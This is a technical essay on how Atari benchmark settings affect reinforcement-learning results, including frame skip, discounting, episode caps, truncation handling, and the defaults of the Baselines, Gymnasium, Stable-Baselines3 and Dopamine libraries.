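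Machado and colleagues note that in Q\*bert, a direction still held when the character lands can send it off the pyramid. They raise this as a problem with random delays, but a long frame skip creates the same danger.

The best action in a given position can also depend on the skip. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues built a grid maze with pits, where the agent lost 1 point for every move and more for entering a pit, and a random move sometimes replaced the one it chose. Near the pits, the best policy differed between skips of 1 and 3 because longer moves made pits harder to avoid.

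### How skipping stretches the discount

Researchers usually set the discount factor per decision step and leave it at 0.99 regardless of the frame skip. With a longer skip, each step covers more game time, so the same discount factor gives more weight to rewards further ahead in the game.

| Frame skip | Game time covered by 100 decision steps | Weight of a reward 10 seconds away | Present value of 3 points in 10 seconds |
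|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 frames (1.7 seconds) | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 400 frames (6.7 seconds) | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1,600 frames (26.7 seconds) | 0.69 | 2.06 |

Suppose an agent can have either 1 point now or 3 points in ten seconds, and its rewards aren't clipped. Waiting gives the higher raw game score. Under the training objective, however, taking the single point is worth more at skips of 1 and 4, and waiting is worth more only at 16. The agent could carry out either plan at all three skips, so the discount alone reverses the choice. The two options have equal discounted value when the wait is about 109 decision steps, which is 1.8 seconds at skip 1, 7.3 seconds at skip 4 and 29 seconds at skip 16.

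A researcher who wants to change the skip without changing the horizon has to adjust the discount factor as well:

γ_new = γ_old^(k_new / k_old)

Going from a skip of 4 to 16, 0.99 becomes about 0.961. Going from 4 to 1, it becomes about 0.9975.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues build this adjustment into their theory by discounting a decision that lasts k frames by γᵏ, which lets them say that frame skipping, unlike lowering the discount factor, doesn't change the definition of long-term reward. That isn't true for an Atari agent whose discount factor stays at 0.99 per decision regardless of the skip length.

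A longer frame skip extends the agent's horizon, which brings the training objective closer to the raw, undiscounted game score. The agent also loses some control, so the net effect depends on the game.

### Five frames, four frames and invisible lasers

Machado and colleagues trace frame skipping on the ALE to Naddaf's 2010 work. The early papers by Bellemare and colleagues used a skip of 5, and DQN used 4, now the usual value. That change cuts the game time in 100 decision steps from 8.3 seconds to 6.7, so the same discount factor discounts rewards more steeply per second of game time.

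In the 2013 version of DQN, Mnih and colleagues used a frame skip of 4 in every game except Space Invaders. They used 3 there because the lasers' blinking made them invisible to the agent at a skip of 4.

The lasers can disappear when the frame skip is a multiple of the period at which they blink. Suppose the console draws them only on even frames. At a skip of 4, an agent that starts on frame 1 sees frames 1, 5, 9 and 13, which are all odd, so it never sees a laser. At a skip of 3, it sees frames 1, 4, 7 and 10, which alternate between odd and even, so a stack of four images always contains two with lasers.

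Pooling two neighbouring frames removes the need for an exception, because one is always odd and the other even. Earlier ALE agents averaged the colours of two frames instead, which also keeps a flickering object visible but makes it fainter. The 2015 version of DQN added pooling, so it could use a skip of 4 in every game.

Mnih and colleagues describe the skip of 3 as the only difference in settings between their seven games. The discount factor therefore stayed the same, and 100 decision steps covered 5 seconds in Space Invaders but 6.7 seconds elsewhere. The shorter skip fixed a problem with what the agent could see, but it also made the agent discount future rewards slightly more per second of play. This was unlucky because the same paper lists Space Invaders among the games that call for strategies over long time scales. The extra discounting probably explains little of the gap between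 DQN's average of 581 points and the human player's 3,690.

### Why an agent with less control can learn more

Skipping saves computation, which was DQN's reason for using it, but it can also make a task easier to learn. Learned action values contain errors. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues show that if every estimate is within ε of the true value, choosing actions by those estimates loses at most

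2ε × γᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

compared with the best policy at that skip. With a discount of 0.9975 per frame, the factor after 2ε is about 397 at skip 1, 99 at skip 4 and 24 at skip 16. Fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to add up. The total loss has one part that grows with the skip, through the price of inertia, and another that shrinks with it. A moderate skip should therefore do best when repetition costs little and the estimates are poor.

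The grid maze results fit this prediction. To imitate an imprecise network, the researchers made random pairs of neighbouring squares share their values. The learner then did best with a skip above 1, even though longer skips lowered the score that perfect play could reach.

If an Atari agent keeps γ at 0.99 per decision, the factor is 99 for any frame skip. A longer skip therefore extends the agent's horizon in game time but leaves the level of error unchanged.

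Frame skipping also improves exploration. If an agent moves left or right at random on each frame, its moves mostly cancel, and after one second it is typically about 8 frames' worth of movement from where it started. If it holds each random choice for four frames, the distance is about 15 frames' worth. In a simulated soccer task, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues found that a defender acting at random stopped the attack in 10% of episodes when it chose a new action at every step, and in 15% when it held each choice for 128 steps.

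In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) found that a frame skip of 4 significantly improved performance in two-player versions of Pong and Space Invaders, while reward clipping and sticky actions made no significant difference. One of their explanations is that skipping shortens the delay between a shot and its reward. If a shot takes a second to hit, the reward arrives 60 decisions later at skip 1 and 15 decisions later at skip 4. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the reward to 0.55 of its value at skip 1 and 0.86 at skip 4. They give no scores for the frame-skip comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

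In experiments on the first-person shooter Doom, *ViZDoom* (2016) found that agents learned most slowly without frame skipping, and that skips of 4 to 10 gave the best balance between learning speed and final performance. But all the agents had the same discount factor, 0.99, and the same number of learning steps, so those with longer skips had longer horizons in game time and saw more of the game. Either difference could account for their advantage.

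In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link arm as fast as possible. The task has no discount, so frame skipping can't change how far ahead the discount makes the agent look. After 8,000 episodes of training, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues got the best results with a skip of 3. They also tried shortening the horizon with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of skipping. This cut the time to finish by 11.8 steps, to 95.6, but a skip of 5 without discounting cut it further, so skipping can evidently help even when it leaves the objective unchanged.

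### Atari results at longer skips

In 2015, Braylan and colleagues treated the frame skip as a parameter to tune. According to *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016), their agent did best in Seaquest at a skip of 180 frames, or one decision every three seconds. They evolved their networks by selecting for game score, so the longer skip's effect on discounting can't explain the result.

Memorization might explain the advantage of long frame skips. Machado and colleagues cite the work reporting this advantage as evidence that agents could exploit the early ALE's lack of randomness. At a skip of 180 frames, a minute of play takes only 20 choices, so a good sequence is much easier to find. Repeating the experiment with sticky actions would show how much of the advantage remains.

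Long frame skips hurt performance in Breakout. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), which trained networks on the contents of the console's memory, cites Braylan and colleagues' finding that a skip of 30 is disastrous in that game. It therefore tested Breakout only at shorter skips, and a skip of 8 did slightly worse than 4. It tested Seaquest at skips of both 8 and 30.

| Network | Breakout, skip 8 | Seaquest, skip 8 | Seaquest, skip 30 |
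|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only, smaller | 82.87 | 2,064 | 2,093 |
| Memory only, larger | 102.64 | 2,284 | 2,044 |

In Seaquest, going from about seven decisions a second to two made little difference to the smaller network's best score and lowered the larger network's by about a tenth. The results also varied less at higher skips, which surprised the researchers. The contrast with Breakout makes sense, since a paddle that can't change direction for half a second will often miss the ball.

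In 2025, Castro varied DQN's frame skip on five games, with five runs per setting, and found that it could greatly affect scores. Castro takes the effects of skipping and stacking as a sign that the ALE's screen images don't show the game's full state. This inference is reasonable for stacking, because extra images would add nothing if one image showed everything. The effect of skipping is weaker evidence, because skipping also changes which policies are available and how quickly rewards are discounted in game time. It would therefore alter scores even if the agent could see the console's entire memory.

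### Letting the agent choose how long to act

If Breakout needs quick corrections and Seaquest tolerates slow ones, an agent might do better by choosing its own skip. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* has the network learn the skip. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe related work that let an agent choose between 4 and 20 frames, and a successor, FiGAR (Fine Grained Action Repetition), that offered a wider range. They credit FiGAR with significant improvements in many Atari games.

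In the paper's soccer experiments, adding long actions to the list of choices brought no appreciable benefit, and neither did a penalty for switching actions. A version of FiGAR that chose among repeats of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 did learn, but after 50,000 episodes it was still well behind an agent with a fixed repeat of 32. The successful method kept the repeat constant within each episode and used a separate routine to learn which value to use. The routine soon settled on 31 as the best of its options.

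When an agent learns how long to repeat each action, the discount should also depend on how many frames each decision lasts, as it does in the work of Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues. With a fixed discount per decision, the agent would favour long actions just because they reduce the number of decisions before a reward. For example, at 0.99 per decision, a reward 400 frames away is worth 0.37 of its full value if the agent acts in blocks of 4 frames, which takes 100 decisions, and 0.82 if it acts in blocks of 20, which takes 20 decisions.

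### Comparison with human reactions

Another defence of frame skipping is that it makes comparisons with human players fairer. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* notes that skipping few frames lets a network learn strategies that rely on superhuman reflexes.

A skip of 4 removes only a little of an agent's reaction-time advantage over people. People typically need about a quarter of a second, or 15 frames, to respond to an event on a screen. If the event occurs at a random moment, an agent with a skip of 4 responds after two frames on average and never waits more than four. Even at a skip of 16, the average wait is only 8 frames.

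Frame skipping is also a poor imitation of human reaction limits. A person reacts slowly but can see a ball coming and time a button press between two of the agent's decision points. The agent reacts immediately at each decision point but can't change its action until the next one. Delaying the agent's observations by a quarter of a second, while letting it act on any frame, would imitate human limits more closely.

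### Skips that multiply

Both the emulator and a wrapper can repeat actions. If each has a skip of 4, the wrapper sends the agent's chosen action four times and the emulator holds it for four frames each time, for an effective skip of 16. This mistake is easy to make because the ALE's own skip is 4 by default, according to Castro's list of its options. Anyone who adds a wrapper with a skip of 4 has to set the emulator's skip to 1 to get the usual skip of 4.

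The agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* have an effective skip of 16 for this reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward about 18 seconds away would count half as much as an immediate one, compared with 4.6 seconds at a skip of 4. A stack of four images would span just over a second of play instead of a quarter of a second.

Multiplied skips can also make the lasers invisible again. Suppose the emulator returns only every fourth frame, and the wrapper pools the last two of the four images it receives. Those are frames 12 and 16, so an object that the console draws only on odd frames appears in neither.

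Some researchers combine skips on purpose. *V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general AI models can learn games from demonstration videos. It repeats each action up to five times on top of the emulator's usual skip of 4. In Seaquest, one decision lasts 20 frames, with the chosen action sent for the first 8 and a do-nothing input for the other 12. The submarine can therefore make a short move and then stop, which restores some of the control lost to plain repetition. The researchers tuned the skips so that a person could still follow every important object, and rejected games where that wasn't possible. In Tennis, their code advances one frame at a time to catch the moment when the ball changes direction.

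### Frames and steps as units

A training budget of "10 million" can mean very different amounts of play, depending on the unit and the skip.

| Frame skip | 10 million decision steps, in frames | Game time | 200 million frames, in decision steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1.9 days | 200 million |
| 4 | 40 million | 7.7 days | 50 million |
| 16 | 160 million | 31 days | 12.5 million |

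The confusion goes back to the first DQN paper, where Mnih and colleagues give, in one sentence, the length of training as 10 million frames and the size of the agent's memory as the one million most recent frames. The memory stores one transition per decision, so a million entries cover about four million frames of the game. The paper doesn't specify whether the 10 million includes skipped frames. The agent trained on about 46 hours of play if it does and nearly eight days if it doesn't.

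The later standard of 200 million frames is clearer, but errors still occur. Castro's paper equates it with about 38 hours of play instead of 38 days. The 100,000 decision steps of Atari-100K are 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours of play. A reader who mistook the steps for frames would think the agents had played for less than half an hour.

Whether training is measured in decisions or frames matters most when two agents have different skips. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* advertises that its agent made a fifth as many decisions as the published agents used for comparison, 10 million against 50 million. In frames, the budgets are 160 million and 200 million, so its agent had 80% as many. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like test of how efficiently the agents learn. Its comparisons with its own baseline agents are sounder in this respect, because those agents had the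 same skip.

Decision steps are the better unit for estimating the computation used in play, most of which goes into choosing actions, while frames are better for measuring how much of the game the agent has experienced. Machado and colleagues recommend including skipped frames when reporting the amount of training data. If a paper also states the effective skip, readers can convert between the units and work out how many seconds of play the discount factor covers.

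## Caps on episode length

Researchers usually stop an Atari game after a fixed amount of play, even if the player still has lives left. They state this cap in minutes, frames or decision steps, so the same limit can appear as three different numbers.

| Cap | Frames | Decision steps at a frame skip of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 18,000 | 4,500 |
| 30 minutes | 108,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 hours | 21.6 million | 5.4 million |

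In 2015, Mnih and colleagues evaluated DQN with a 5-minute cap. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, Machado and colleagues kept that limit, but most papers of the late 2010s allowed 30 minutes. A practical reason for a cap, given in the 2013 ALE paper, is that a few games might otherwise never end.

A cap on episode length limits the score an agent can reach during evaluation. During training, it can also change what the agent learns if the learning code treats the time limit as the end of the game.

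### Termination and truncation

An episode terminates when the game ends and no more reward can follow. A time limit truncates an episode by stopping a game that could have continued. The ALE's current interface has a separate flag for each case, as described in *AtariBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models on Atari games. The learning code still has to treat the two flags differently.

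Suppose an agent is playing Atlantis, in which the player defends a city by shooting down passing ships. On the last decision step before the cap, it earns a clipped reward of 1, and its network puts the value of the next state at 7. If the code treats the cut as termination, the learning target is

y = 1

If it treats the cut as truncation, the target is

y = 1 + 0.99 × 7 = 7.93

Life-loss termination also uses the first formula, but in that case the player has lost a life. No event in the game triggers a time limit, and the agent may have been playing perfectly when it is reached.

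Either target can be right, depending on the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) distinguishes tasks that last a fixed time from tasks that could go on indefinitely but are interrupted only to give the agent more varied experience. In the first kind, rewards after the limit don't count, so the target is 1. In the second kind they do, so the agent should bootstrap from the state where play stopped. The code then has to keep the image of that state. If it stores the opening screen of the next game instead, the agent learns as if the time limit had returned it to the start of the game.

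### Agents that can't see the clock

Most Atari agents can't tell how much time is left in an episode. If the code treats reaching the time limit as termination, the same screen can have a target of 7.93 in the tenth minute and 1 on the last step. The task is then ill-defined for the agent, since the right value, and sometimes the right action, depends on the time left.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has only two states. In the first, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump to the second for a reward of 1. In the second, it is trapped and loses 1 point on every later step. An agent that can see how much time remains waits until the last step and then jumps. An agent that can't see this doesn't know which step is the last, so if the episode lasts three steps or more, its best policy is never to jump.

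In another example, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite one. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the episode lasts at most three steps. The same learning algorithm produced three different policies, depending on how it handled the time limit.

| Treatment of the time limit | Policy learned |
|---|---|
| Termination, no clock | Head for the nearest goal, even if there isn't time to reach it |
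| Termination, with a clock | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Bootstrapping at the limit | Head for the most rewarding goal |

An agent that doesn't observe the time remaining assigns a value of about 31 to a square two moves from the larger reward. The square's true value is 47.5 if at least two steps remain and 0 if only one does.

Correct handling of the limit also made a large difference in simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes, with bootstrapping at the limit, learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the task itself ended at a fixed time and the agent could observe the time, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance.

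Atari caps are much longer than 200 steps, so mistaking truncation for termination should do less harm. To estimate how much, suppose every episode reaches a cap of T decision steps, the agent earns the same reward r on each step, and nothing on the screen reveals the time. One transition in T then has a target without bootstrapping, and the learned value v settles where

v = r + γ(1 − 1/T)v

The agent would learn the same value with no cap and a slightly lower discount factor, γ(1 − 1/T). The table gives the resulting drop in value.

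| Cap | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.997 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 33% | 62% | 83% |
| 4,500 steps (5 minutes) | 2.2% | 6.9% | 18% |
| 27,000 steps (30 minutes) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

For DQN, a 5-minute cap has the same effect as lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to about 0.9898, which will rarely change the best action. The mistake matters more for agents with longer horizons, such as the one Pohlen and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999.

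The estimate doesn't hold if the screen shows how much time has passed, for example because the game gets visibly harder at a steady pace. The agent can then learn that its rewards are about to stop, but at γ = 0.99 this affects only the end of the episode. The cap reduces the value of steady scoring by 22% when ten seconds remain, and by only 1% when thirty seconds remain.

Pardo and colleagues suggest that ALE agents do well without a clock partly because they hardly ever reach the 5-minute limit. By 2019 this was no longer true of good agents. Toromanoff and colleagues list scores for Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, with 5-minute and 30-minute limits. The scores differ in 26 of 61 games, so at least some episodes in each of those 26 lasted longer than 5 minutes.

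An agent's stored experience also becomes misleading as the agent improves and reaches the limit more often, because old transitions reflect a different chance of a timeout. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues found that a large replay memory badly slowed learning when the code treated timeouts as termination, but that memory size hardly mattered when the code bootstrapped at timeouts.

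However, bootstrapping can't make up for missing experience. An agent whose training games always stop after five minutes is never trained on later play, so a 30-minute evaluation may put it in situations it has never encountered.

### More time, more points

Toromanoff and colleagues measured how much the cap affects evaluation scores. They trained Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, which replaces one of Rainbow's six components with a newer method, for 200 million frames per game. Training had no time cap except a rule that ended games in which the agent was stuck. They recorded scores after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and at the end of the episode. Because they scored the same agents at all three points, any difference comes from the time allowed.

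| Game | Agent | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Rainbow | 129,392 | 858,765 | Endless |
| Atlantis | Rainbow-IQN | 130,475 | 839,433 | Endless |
| Enduro | Rainbow | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| Enduro | Rainbow-IQN | 373 | 2,317 | 5,147 |
| Asteroids | Rainbow | 1,717 | 1,717 | 1,717 |
| Asteroids | Rainbow-IQN | 30,839 | 159,426 | Endless |

"Endless" means the agent was still gaining points after 100 hours. In Atlantis and the racing game Enduro, the agents survive and score at a nearly steady rate, so they earn slightly more than six times as many points in 30 minutes as in 5. In Asteroids, Rainbow dies early, so extra time doesn't raise its score.

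The limit can change which agent is ahead. In Atlantis and Enduro, Rainbow-IQN leads by about 1% at 5 minutes, and Rainbow leads at 30 minutes. These differences are too small to mean much, since each agent had only one training run in these games. But in Enduro, Rainbow's lead grows to 17% without a limit.

Short caps favour agents that score quickly, and long caps favour agents that survive. If an agent earns c points a minute and faces a constant risk of dying that gives it an average game of L minutes, its expected score under a cap of H minutes is

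c × L × (1 − e^(−H/L))

Suppose a fast agent earns 1,000 points a minute and lasts 10 minutes on average, while a durable one earns 800 a minute and lasts 60.

| Cap | Fast agent | Durable agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,935 | 3,838 |
| 30 minutes | 9,502 | 18,887 |
| None | 10,000 | 48,000 |

If two agents both survive until the cap, their scores depend only on how fast they earn points, and in some games their speeds barely differ. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that three strong agents, Rainbow, Ape-X and IQN, have almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three reach the 30-minute limit. As agents improve, such ties become more common, and fewer games show which algorithm is better.

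The cap also affects comparisons with people. The human tester in the 2015 DQN paper played for at most 5 minutes at a time. Based on the random-play and human scores that Toromanoff and colleagues give, Rainbow's human-normalized score in Atlantis is about 1,570% after 5 minutes of play and 12,230% after 30, although the agent is no more skilful.

People set world records over several hours of play and couldn't have reached them in the 30 minutes that the cap allows. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore argue for removing the cap and measuring agents against the records. On their scale, random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%.

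| Time allowed | Rainbow median | Rainbow mean | Rainbow games above record | Rainbow-IQN median | Rainbow-IQN mean | Rainbow-IQN games above record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Rainbow's median score with a 30-minute cap is the same as Rainbow-IQN's with a 5-minute cap, so a reader who overlooked the caps could mistake the effect of up to 25 extra minutes of play for an improvement in the algorithm.

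However, the gains from removing the limit depend heavily on the table's rule of counting endless games as 200% of the world record. Rainbow's median rises from 2.61% to 2.83% only because one such game, Defender, moves from the lower half of the list to the upper half. After 30 minutes of Defender, Rainbow had averaged 30,976 points, about 0.4% of the way from random play to the record. Defender and Atlantis together account for about 6.8 of the 7.5 percentage points gained in Rainbow's mean. The scores for individual games are better evidence that the cap matters.

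### A disputed score in Atlantis

The highest score that Toromanoff and colleagues found for Atlantis was 2,311,815, from the paper that introduced PPO. They consider this score almost certainly wrong because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

Rainbow earns about 29,000 points a minute in Atlantis, so it would need about 80 minutes to match PPO's score of roughly 2.3 million. PPO could in principle score faster, but strong agents get nearly equal scores, which suggests that the game itself limits how fast an agent can score.

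The number may still be a correct count from a longer game, in which case the error would be comparing it with 30-minute scores. Toromanoff and colleagues add that the paper on C51, another descendant of DQN, made the same mistake and was later corrected.

### Refusing to serve in Tennis

In Tennis, an agent that plays at random loses far more points than it wins, with an average score of −23.9. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents learn to avoid these losses by not serving, so the match does not proceed. Rainbow-IQN averaged −3.19 after 10 million frames of training and about zero from 50 million onwards, and Rainbow ended at exactly zero.

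An agent that expects to lose points by serving does better to wait, with or without a time cap, because waiting neither gains nor loses points. The cap turns a stalled match into a finished episode with a score of 0, but it doesn't create the reason to stall. The value of waiting forever is 0 whether the game continues, the code treats the cutoff as termination, or the agent bootstraps from a state in which it will also wait.

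The experiment also suggests that caps don't cause stalling, since both agents learned to stall without a 5- or 30-minute cap in training. The test is imperfect because the rule for stuck games would still have ended a match after five minutes without a point. A cap mainly keeps stalling manageable for the experimenter, since a single match with no limit of any kind could use up the rest of the training run.

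Each point in Tennis is already worth 1 or −1, so reward clipping doesn't explain the waiting either. Winning would be better than waiting by both the training objective and the raw game score, so the waiting is a failure to learn. The agent doesn't win enough points early on to discover that serving can lead to a positive reward.

The usual scoring hides the failure. The human tester averaged −8.3, so an agent that never serves has a human-normalized score of 153%.

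### Five minutes without a reward

Removing the time cap exposed faults in the emulator. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Battle Zone consistently got stuck, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the episode. Yars' Revenge also got stuck, but less often. A single occurrence could ruin a training run. The team discovered these faults by chance, so other games may have them too.

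Agents can also get stuck without any fault in the emulator. In Breakout and many other games, the player has to press a particular button, usually fire, to start the game. Some games require this again after each lost life. An agent that hasn't learned to press it can fill its memory with useless transitions.

Toromanoff and colleagues propose ending an episode after five minutes (18,000 frames) without any reward, with an overall limit of 100 hours. An agent that keeps scoring can then play on, while a frozen game ends after five minutes.

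This rule favours small, regular rewards. An agent that repeats a loop worth 10 points every two seconds earns 9,000 points under the usual 30-minute cap, but 1.8 million in 100 hours. The same loop can therefore produce a mediocre score under the usual cap and an excellent one under the new rule. An endless game counts as 200% of the record, so an agent that scores slowly but never dies gets the same mark as one that scores quickly.

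The rule penalizes plans whose rewards come late. If the first points in a game were six minutes away, the episode would end before the agent could reach them. For most agents this makes little difference to learning, because at γ = 0.99 a reward five minutes away has practically no weight. It matters more for agents designed to explore and for methods that select policies by their whole-game score.

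An agent that expects only to lose points can also use the five-minute rule to end the game before its score drops. In Tennis, it can end the match at 0 by not serving for five minutes. An ordinary cap allows the same thing, but the agent has to wait longer. It is unclear whether a lost point restarts the five minutes. If it does, an agent that keeps losing points can play longer than one that neither wins nor loses any.

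Toromanoff and colleagues average scores over the last 100 training episodes, which also works poorly for endless games. A hundred games of 100 hours each would take 2.16 billion frames, more than ten times the training budget. For such games, they report "infinite gameplay" instead of a measured average.

### Time limits in 2026

Some researchers now set limits for individual games. In *ANO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a new variant of PPO with older algorithms on 40 Atari games. Atlantis had no default limit on episode length in their setup, and a good agent could play forever, so they capped that game alone at 27,000 steps, the usual 30 minutes.

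Zhang and colleagues needed another cap for TRPO, the algorithm that preceded PPO. In Elevator Action and Tutankham, some of its policies stopped ending their episodes, often while scoring almost nothing. An episode that never ends has no final score, so they describe the result as undefined rather than low. They retrained TRPO with a cap of 30,000 steps, about 33 minutes, to get comparable scores. The ALE's frame cap was meant to solve this same problem, which here arose from bad play as well as good.

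Long episodes also leave few games to average. Zhang and colleagues base each run's final score on the last 2% of training, or 120,000 of 6 million steps. In Atlantis, only four full games at the cap fit in that period.

Pitfall! has a twenty-minute timer that is part of the game and visible on the screen, so the episode really terminates when it runs out. A 30-minute cap therefore has no effect. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) disables the timer by repeatedly writing 19:59 into the console's memory, so that its agents can explore without interruption. The timer runs normally when the final policies are evaluated, so the reported scores still come from the original game.

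*AtariBench* departs furthest from the original episode. Each model plays for a fixed window of 30 seconds, and if the game ends early, a new one starts immediately. The benchmark uses a fixed window because, with ordinary endings, a short instruction to survive could change both the length of an episode and its score. It counts 30 frames as one second, so at the console's actual speed the window covers only 15 seconds of play.

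If the score is totaled over a fixed window and the game restarts immediately after a loss, an agent that loses a game gives up only the time it takes to start scoring again. It could even gain if the opening offers easier points than the position it left. The score then depends mostly on how fast the agent collects points, and very little on how long it could have survived.

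## How the settings spread and why scores stopped being comparable

In 2013, before Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN, Bellemare and colleagues published a set of ALE results and a method for producing them. Their agents were simpler than DQN and computed values from hand-designed features of the screen. By 2015, DQN differed from that first benchmark in nearly every setting between the game and the agent.

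| Setting | ALE benchmark (2013) | DQN (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| End of a training episode | Game over | Lost life |
| Reward | Points divided by the size of the first reward | Sign of the points |
| Frame skip | 5 | 4 |
| Treatment of flicker | Average of two frames | Larger value of each pixel |
| Random start | None | Up to 30 no-op inputs |
| Amount of training | 5,000 episodes | 200 million frames |
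| Policy scored | The last one | The best one found |

Measuring training in frames was an improvement on the 2013 rule, under which an agent whose games lasted one minute trained on 18 million frames and one whose games lasted five minutes trained on 90 million. Machado and colleagues point out that the older rule gives extra practice to agents that learn quickly, which exaggerates their lead.

Scoring the best policy made results harder to interpret. Mnih and colleagues tested their network at intervals during training and kept the version that scored highest. The highest of many noisy scores usually overstates the agent's skill. If that skill never changed and 200 test scores varied only by chance in a normal distribution, the best would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Testing the chosen network again removes this bias, but readers still can't tell whether the agent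 later got worse. Machado and colleagues show such a decline in Centipede, where a successor to the 2013 agents reached a high score early and then collapsed, while DQN's scores stayed lower but steadier.

### DQN's descendants

Most agents built on DQN kept its practice of ending training episodes when the agent lost a life. Machado and colleagues list Double DQN among the work that did this. They also list research from the same years, mostly on agents unrelated to DQN, that ended episodes only at game over. C51, Rainbow and IQN followed DQN, and none of them trained with sticky actions.

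Other settings changed from paper to paper. The blog post *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* (yobibyte, 2017) reviews seven well-known papers, starting with DQN, and concludes that almost every one had its own evaluation procedure. During evaluation, DQN made 5% of its moves at random, a tuned version of Double DQN made 1%, and a later variant called the dueling network made 0.1%.

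One team started its evaluation games from 100 positions saved from a human player's games. This stops an agent from replaying a memorized opening, but it also changes the possible scores. Machado and colleagues note that an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong but not in one it joins late.

Another team, whose agent learned partly from human demonstrations, replaced clipping with

r′ = sgn(r) log(1 + |r|)

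Under this formula, a reward of 1,600 points counts about 3.1 times as much as one of 10 points. It counts 160 times as much in the game's own score, and the two count the same under clipping. The same paper used 42 games instead of the usual 49 or 57, and it reported Double DQN scores very different from those published earlier in games such as Assault and Video Pinball. yobibyte could not find the reason for the difference.

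In the 2015 DQN paper, the random player whose score defines 0% on the human-normalized scale used a different frame skip from DQN. It chose a new action every sixth frame, to match how fast a person can press the fire button, while DQN chose one every fourth frame. Mnih and colleagues also tested a random player that acted on every frame and found little difference.

### OpenAI Baselines

A researcher who wanted to build on DQN in 2016 had to piece these settings together from papers and old code. OpenAI (2017) complained that many papers left out tricks their results depended on. It found subtle bugs in six of ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms, some of which inflated the reported scores. On May 24, 2017, it began releasing its own implementations as OpenAI Baselines, starting with DQN and three variants. It wanted to keep new methods from looking good only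 because they were compared with buggy or badly tuned versions of old ones.

Preprocessing was one source of such bugs. OpenAI's DQN at first did badly in Seaquest because the conversion to greyscale weighted green incorrectly, which made the fish disappear from the agent's images.

Baselines packaged the Atari settings as wrappers that anyone could import. In a copy of the wrapper file, *atari wrappers*, one function opens a game, adds the random no-op start and the frame skip of 4, and sets no time limit unless the user asks for one. A second function, labeled "DeepMind-style Atari" in a comment, adds life-loss termination and sign clipping by default, so a user could get the DQN objective without knowing it.

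The wrappers also make life-loss termination hard to study on its own. In any game that uses the fire button, they press it after every reset. When a lost life counts as the end of an episode, the training program resets the environment after each life, so the wrapper presses fire each time. If the user turns life-loss termination off, the wrapper presses fire only at the start of a new game. In Breakout, where the ball doesn't appear until the player presses fire, the agent then has to learn to serve the other four balls itself. An experiment that switches off only this option therefore changes the learning target and also gives the agent a new task.

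Later libraries copied the file, often with its comments. OpenRL still has the comment explaining that DeepMind ended episodes at a lost life for "the DQN and co.", and so does Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* documentation page. The actor-critic library's code credits OpenAI for its wrappers. pytorch-seed-rl has a function with the same name as the one in Baselines, and it also turns on life-loss termination and clipping by default. EnvPool, which runs many games in parallel, offers both options but leaves them off by default.

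### Defaults that disagree

In 2025, Castro compiled the default settings of popular libraries. CleanRL, a collection of single-file implementations, shares a column with Stable-Baselines3 because both use the same wrappers. Castro, Moitra and colleagues introduced the Dopamine library in 2018.

| Setting | Gymnasium | Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL | Dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most no-op inputs at the start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
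| Image size | 84 × 84 | 84 × 84 | 84 × 84 |
| Greyscale | On | On | On |
| Pooling of two frames | On | On | On |
| Life-loss termination | Off | On | Off |
| Reward clipping | On | On | On |
| Fire pressed after a reset | Not listed | On | Not listed |

The libraries use the same image settings but differ on whether losing a life ends an episode. Of the two, only the life-loss setting can change how policies rank. Castro calls the inconsistency frustrating.

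One entry in Castro's table doesn't match the current code. Gymnasium's preprocessing wrapper returns the total points from the skipped frames and has no option for clipping. The Arcade Learning Environment's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* supports this reading. It describes a fast way to run many games at once that clips rewards by default, and its settings for matching Gymnasium's wrapper turn clipping off. Anyone who relied on Castro's table and used Gymnasium's wrapper alone would therefore train on unclipped rewards while believing they were clipped. With DQN's usual learning rate, the result could look like a failure of the algorithm.

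The entries for life-loss termination are right, but the option works differently in the two libraries. After a lost life, Gymnasium restarts the whole game, while Stable-Baselines3 continues it with the remaining lives. Gymnasium's documentation also mentions that Machado and colleagues advise against the option, but the example that follows turns it on, so users who copy the example get it too.

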